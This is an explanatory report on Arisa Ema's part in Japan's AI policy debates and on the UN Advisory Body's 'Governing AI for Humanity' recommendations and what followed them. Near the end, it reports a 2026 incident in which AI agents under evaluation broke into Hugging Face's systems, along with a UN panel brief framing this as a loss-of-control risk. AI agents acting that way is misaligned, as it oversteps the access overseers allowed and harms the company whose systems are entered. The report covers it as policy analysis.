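Ema has defended Japan's flexible approach to AI governance. In November 2025 she described it as agile and not reliant on hard law. To make soft law effective, she proposed rewarding companies that practised good governance, along the lines of ESG investing, in which investors consider a company's environmental, social and governance record. She repeated the idea at the panel's meeting on 9 April 2026, asking the government to build such incentives into its investment targets.

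She also argued that companies hesitated to use AI only partly because of technical and legal uncertainty. In her view, they also worried about ethics, fairness and culture, where there is no single right answer, and had nowhere to work through these questions. Ema pointed to the EU and Singapore, which bring philosophers and anthropologists into discussions with engineers, and wanted Japan to do the same. The minutes of three panel meetings record her remarks, which include no call for penalties.

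Her incentives could work for companies that want investment and a good reputation. But investors would need reliable information about how each company behaves, and a company that can raise money without their approval would have little to lose. Incentives also don't directly help people whom AI has already harmed.

Other members have defended the current approach on practical grounds. Okada said in September 2025 that law tends to lag behind new technology, and that this is not always bad because courts, contracts and technical measures can handle some problems better. In April 2026 he wanted the government to make full use of the existing Act, including its investigative powers in serious cases of rights infringement. Miho Naganuma of NEC warned that duties that apply only in Japan would raise costs for companies that operate internationally.

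Ikegai made the best case for a stronger law at the same April meeting. He pointed out that Article 16 of the Act relies on companies to provide information voluntarily, and questioned how effective government guidance could be as AI became part of society's infrastructure. Relying on voluntary disclosure is a serious problem even for supporters of soft law, because the interim report reserved regulation for cases where voluntary efforts fail. The government needs information to recognise those cases, and companies with problems to hide have the least reason to provide it.

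By December 2026 the government was reportedly planning to add penalties to the Act. New talks had also begun on liability for harm caused by AI. A study group on civil liability had taken up the subject by September 2025, according to a Digital Agency briefing. The two reforms would serve different purposes, since penalties could make companies cooperate with investigations and clearer liability rules could help injured people obtain compensation.

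## The UN Advisory Body and "Governing AI for Humanity", 2023–2026

Five months after the AI Strategy Council first met in Tokyo, Ema joined a second advisory body with a much wider remit, the UN Advisory Body. The UN announced it on 26 October 2023 and its members met online the next day, according to a RIKEN AIP (2023) notice that lists Ema as a member. The University of Tokyo published a similar notice, and the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), also includes Ema in its member list.

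The same list includes Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who served with Ema on both the Social Principles council and the AI Strategy Council. Any Japanese idea in the UN text could have come from either of them, or from someone else who had read the Japanese documents.

The terms of reference gave the body a year to recommend how countries should govern AI together. It had to deliver a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed plans for a new international AI agency. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had been Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members.

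The UN counts 39 members from 33 countries, but its sources give different figures for nominations. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives more than 1,800, the same figure as the university's notice, and links it to a call for experts in August 2023. The UN's web page gives more than 2,000. Governments could also nominate people, so the larger figure may combine their nominations with the responses to the public call.

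### Meetings, consultations and a survey

The members split into working groups, which held more than 40 meetings. The whole body met in person three times, in New York in December 2023, Geneva in March 2024 and Singapore in May 2024. It published an interim report in December 2023 and then asked for comments. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a web page on the final report, the body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert discussions and more than 50 consultation sessions.

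By the end of the Singapore meeting, the members had settled most of what they would propose. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a record of an event run by the UN's telecommunications agency, lists six conclusions that Artigas reported from Singapore: scientific information for policymakers, regular dialogue, cooperation on standards, support for the global South, pooled resources and a coordinating mechanism. The final report's seven recommendations cover almost the same points.

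The body also commissioned a survey of AI risks in May 2024, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered. Of these, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Among specific risks, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, 75 per cent about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and fewer than half about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended.

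Women rated all 14 risks higher than men did, with the widest gaps on human rights violations and discrimination. The members concluded that who takes part in making a policy affects which risks it covers, which is similar to Ema's complaint that few women worked on the Social Principles. However, the organisers invited people largely from their own networks, so the percentages may not represent AI experts in general.

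### What changed after the interim report

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's 2023 interim report, proposed five guiding principles for AI governance: it should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside rules on data, involve all countries and many kinds of organisation, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

The interim report also listed seven functions for international institutions, in order of "hardness". The softest was regular scientific assessment, and the hardest were monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and holding countries and companies to agreed norms. The members wanted a new organisation to have some supervisory functions, but they did not choose a particular institution to carry out all seven.

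Some of the organisations that commented wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth". But the feedback on the hardest functions was that states would first have to agree on treaties, and that nobody had yet made the case for enforcement.

The final report turned the softer functions into specific proposals and postponed the harder ones. For example, governments would report incidents voluntarily at a regular meeting. The members also added a proposal on data, which many commenters had asked for, and made human rights more central.

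### The case for a global approach

The members argued that existing efforts to govern AI left three gaps: many countries had no part in these efforts, the initiatives were poorly coordinated, and promises often did not lead to action.

The report's best-known evidence for the first gap is a count of the countries that had joined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group.

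The seven countries that took part in every initiative are the members of the G7. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is better evidence of how many countries were left out, because the list also included broader agreements such as the OECD's AI principles. But the list leaves out UN agreements, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The count therefore shows that many countries were absent from the main initiatives outside the UN, though they may have joined AI agreements through the UN.

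### The seven recommendations

The first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts, inspired partly by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would mostly review existing research, and would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses in development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

The second was a policy dialogue. Governments, companies and civil society groups would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's findings, compare their rules and share information about serious incidents.

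The third was an AI standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps. The main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024 but had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as fairness. The Social Principles have the same problem, as in the example of the company whose model picks 140 men and 60 women. The exchange could show that company the competing definitions, but the members did not want the UN to add its own standards.

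The next three recommendations were meant to help poorer countries use and develop AI. Suppose researchers in a low-income country want to train a small model that gives farmers advice in their own language:

- A capacity development network, linking training centres affiliated with the UN, could teach the researchers and give them access to computers.
- A global fund for AI could help pay for the computing, and for a dataset that no company has a commercial reason to build.
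- A global AI data framework could provide model contracts for sharing data. Farmers could put their records in a data trust, where trustees control access for them, and keep their legal rights.

The members estimated that filling the funding gap would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services from companies. This would be hard to raise through voluntary contributions. The members reported that private companies had given only $83,155 to an existing UN development fund since 2017.

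The last recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, which would support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General.

### Why the members did not propose an agency

The members considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend one for the time being. They had found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also thought the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency had clear limits. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and states control much of the material needed to make them. AI is spread across companies and countries, and weapons based on it may be cheap and easy to conceal.

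The Advisory Body described developments that could justify an agency later, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It accepted that waiting for such threats to appear might leave too little time to respond, and suggested that the scientific panel watch for them in the meantime.

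### What the report can show about Ema's views

The final report opens by describing itself as a "majority consensus" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. Ema's listing as a member therefore shows that she broadly agreed with the report, but not that she agreed with any particular sentence. For example, the report supports calls to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Ema has asked for an open debate on military AI in Japan and joined an international commission on the subject, but neither shows what she thought of that deadline.

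Some passages of the UN report resemble the paper Ema gave the AI Strategy Council in May 2023, which raised dignity, emotional manipulation and remedies for people harmed by AI. The report lists human dignity first among the things AI puts at risk, with manipulation as an example, and describes remedies as mostly absent. However, other members, such as the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum, had long worked on similar problems, and many people asked for remedies during the consultations.

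Statements that Ema signed or that are attributed to her by name are better evidence of her views on international governance than the UN report. When she raised the subject in her 2023 paper and at the AI Strategy Expert Panel in September 2025, she focused on Japan's role. The UN report focused mainly on countries that had been left out, but on both occasions she was advising the Japanese government.

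Some of Ema's UN colleagues promoted the report in the press. The UN's slides list four articles by members, including one by Anna Christmann in a German newspaper and one by Haksoo Ko in a South Korean newspaper. None of the four is by Ema, but the UN describes the list as incomplete.

### What governments did with the advice

On 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, world leaders at the Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that took up several of the report's recommendations.

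| Recommendation | Response in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commitment to set one up |
| Policy dialogue | Commitment to start one, alongside existing UN meetings |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | A request for ways to finance AI training and resources, but no specific commitment to a network |
| Global fund | A request for voluntary financing options that take the proposal into account |
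| Data framework | A call for cooperation on representative, high-quality datasets |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office covering digital technology in general |

The final report could not have produced these commitments by itself in three days. The interim report had already suggested regular scientific assessments, and members of the body had briefed governments several times in early 2024. This earlier work probably influenced the Compact, but governments had their own reasons for wanting a panel and a dialogue.

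The UN set up the office fairly quickly, in 2025, by turning its technology envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has a much wider remit than AI. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for the fund, with a target of $3 billion.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members include the co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, as well as Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Qinghua Lu, a specialist in AI engineering and safety. Guterres's list of recommended experts for the panel included Yutaka Matsuo, the chair of Japan's AI Strategy Council.

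The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel saw a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to govern AI well but could run out of time to respond if they wait until it is conclusive.

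The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with about 1,500 people expected to attend. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, so the meetings are currently less frequent than the two a year the UN Advisory Body wanted.

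In September 2026 the panel published its first single-topic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, lists three conditions that Bengio said had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

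This is close to the first development the UN Advisory Body thought might justify an agency. It is also the kind of risk that worried the experts least in the 2024 survey, although they were judging only the following 18 months. The brief was the sort of early warning the UN Advisory Body had wanted from a panel, but only governments can decide whether to create anything stronger.

### Criticism of the UN's approach

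Some critics doubt that a UN panel can be both scientifically independent and acceptable to governments. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance independence with government support. He adds that work on climate change and biodiversity shows this balance is possible.

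An expert who praises his own government's programme can damage a panel's reputation for independence, even if he is sincere. For example, while presenting the panel's work on governance at the Geneva meeting, Song said that China was systematically helping developing countries build AI capacity through the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, may have given this remark more prominence than it had in the speech.

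Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. He worries that other policies will copy the definition and make those people harder to hold to account. The panel's best defence is a passage, quoted by Salvaggio himself, that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The passage shows that the panel did not ignore human responsibility, but a government could still adopt the definition without it.

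The United States has opposed the UN's role more fundamentally. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the proposed members of the scientific panel, but the General Assembly approved them by a large majority.

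The UN Advisory Body had partly answered this objection in 2024. Its members wrote that global governance of every aspect of AI was "impossible and undesirable", and none of their seven recommendations would let the UN license a model or fine a company. The United States had led the first of two General Assembly resolutions on AI that year, so it had previously accepted the UN as a place to discuss the subject.

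American opposition is still a serious practical problem. The UN Advisory Body wanted the panel to narrow the knowledge gap between the leading AI companies, many of which are American, and everyone else. The panel can review published research without US support, but it has no power to make the companies disclose anything more.
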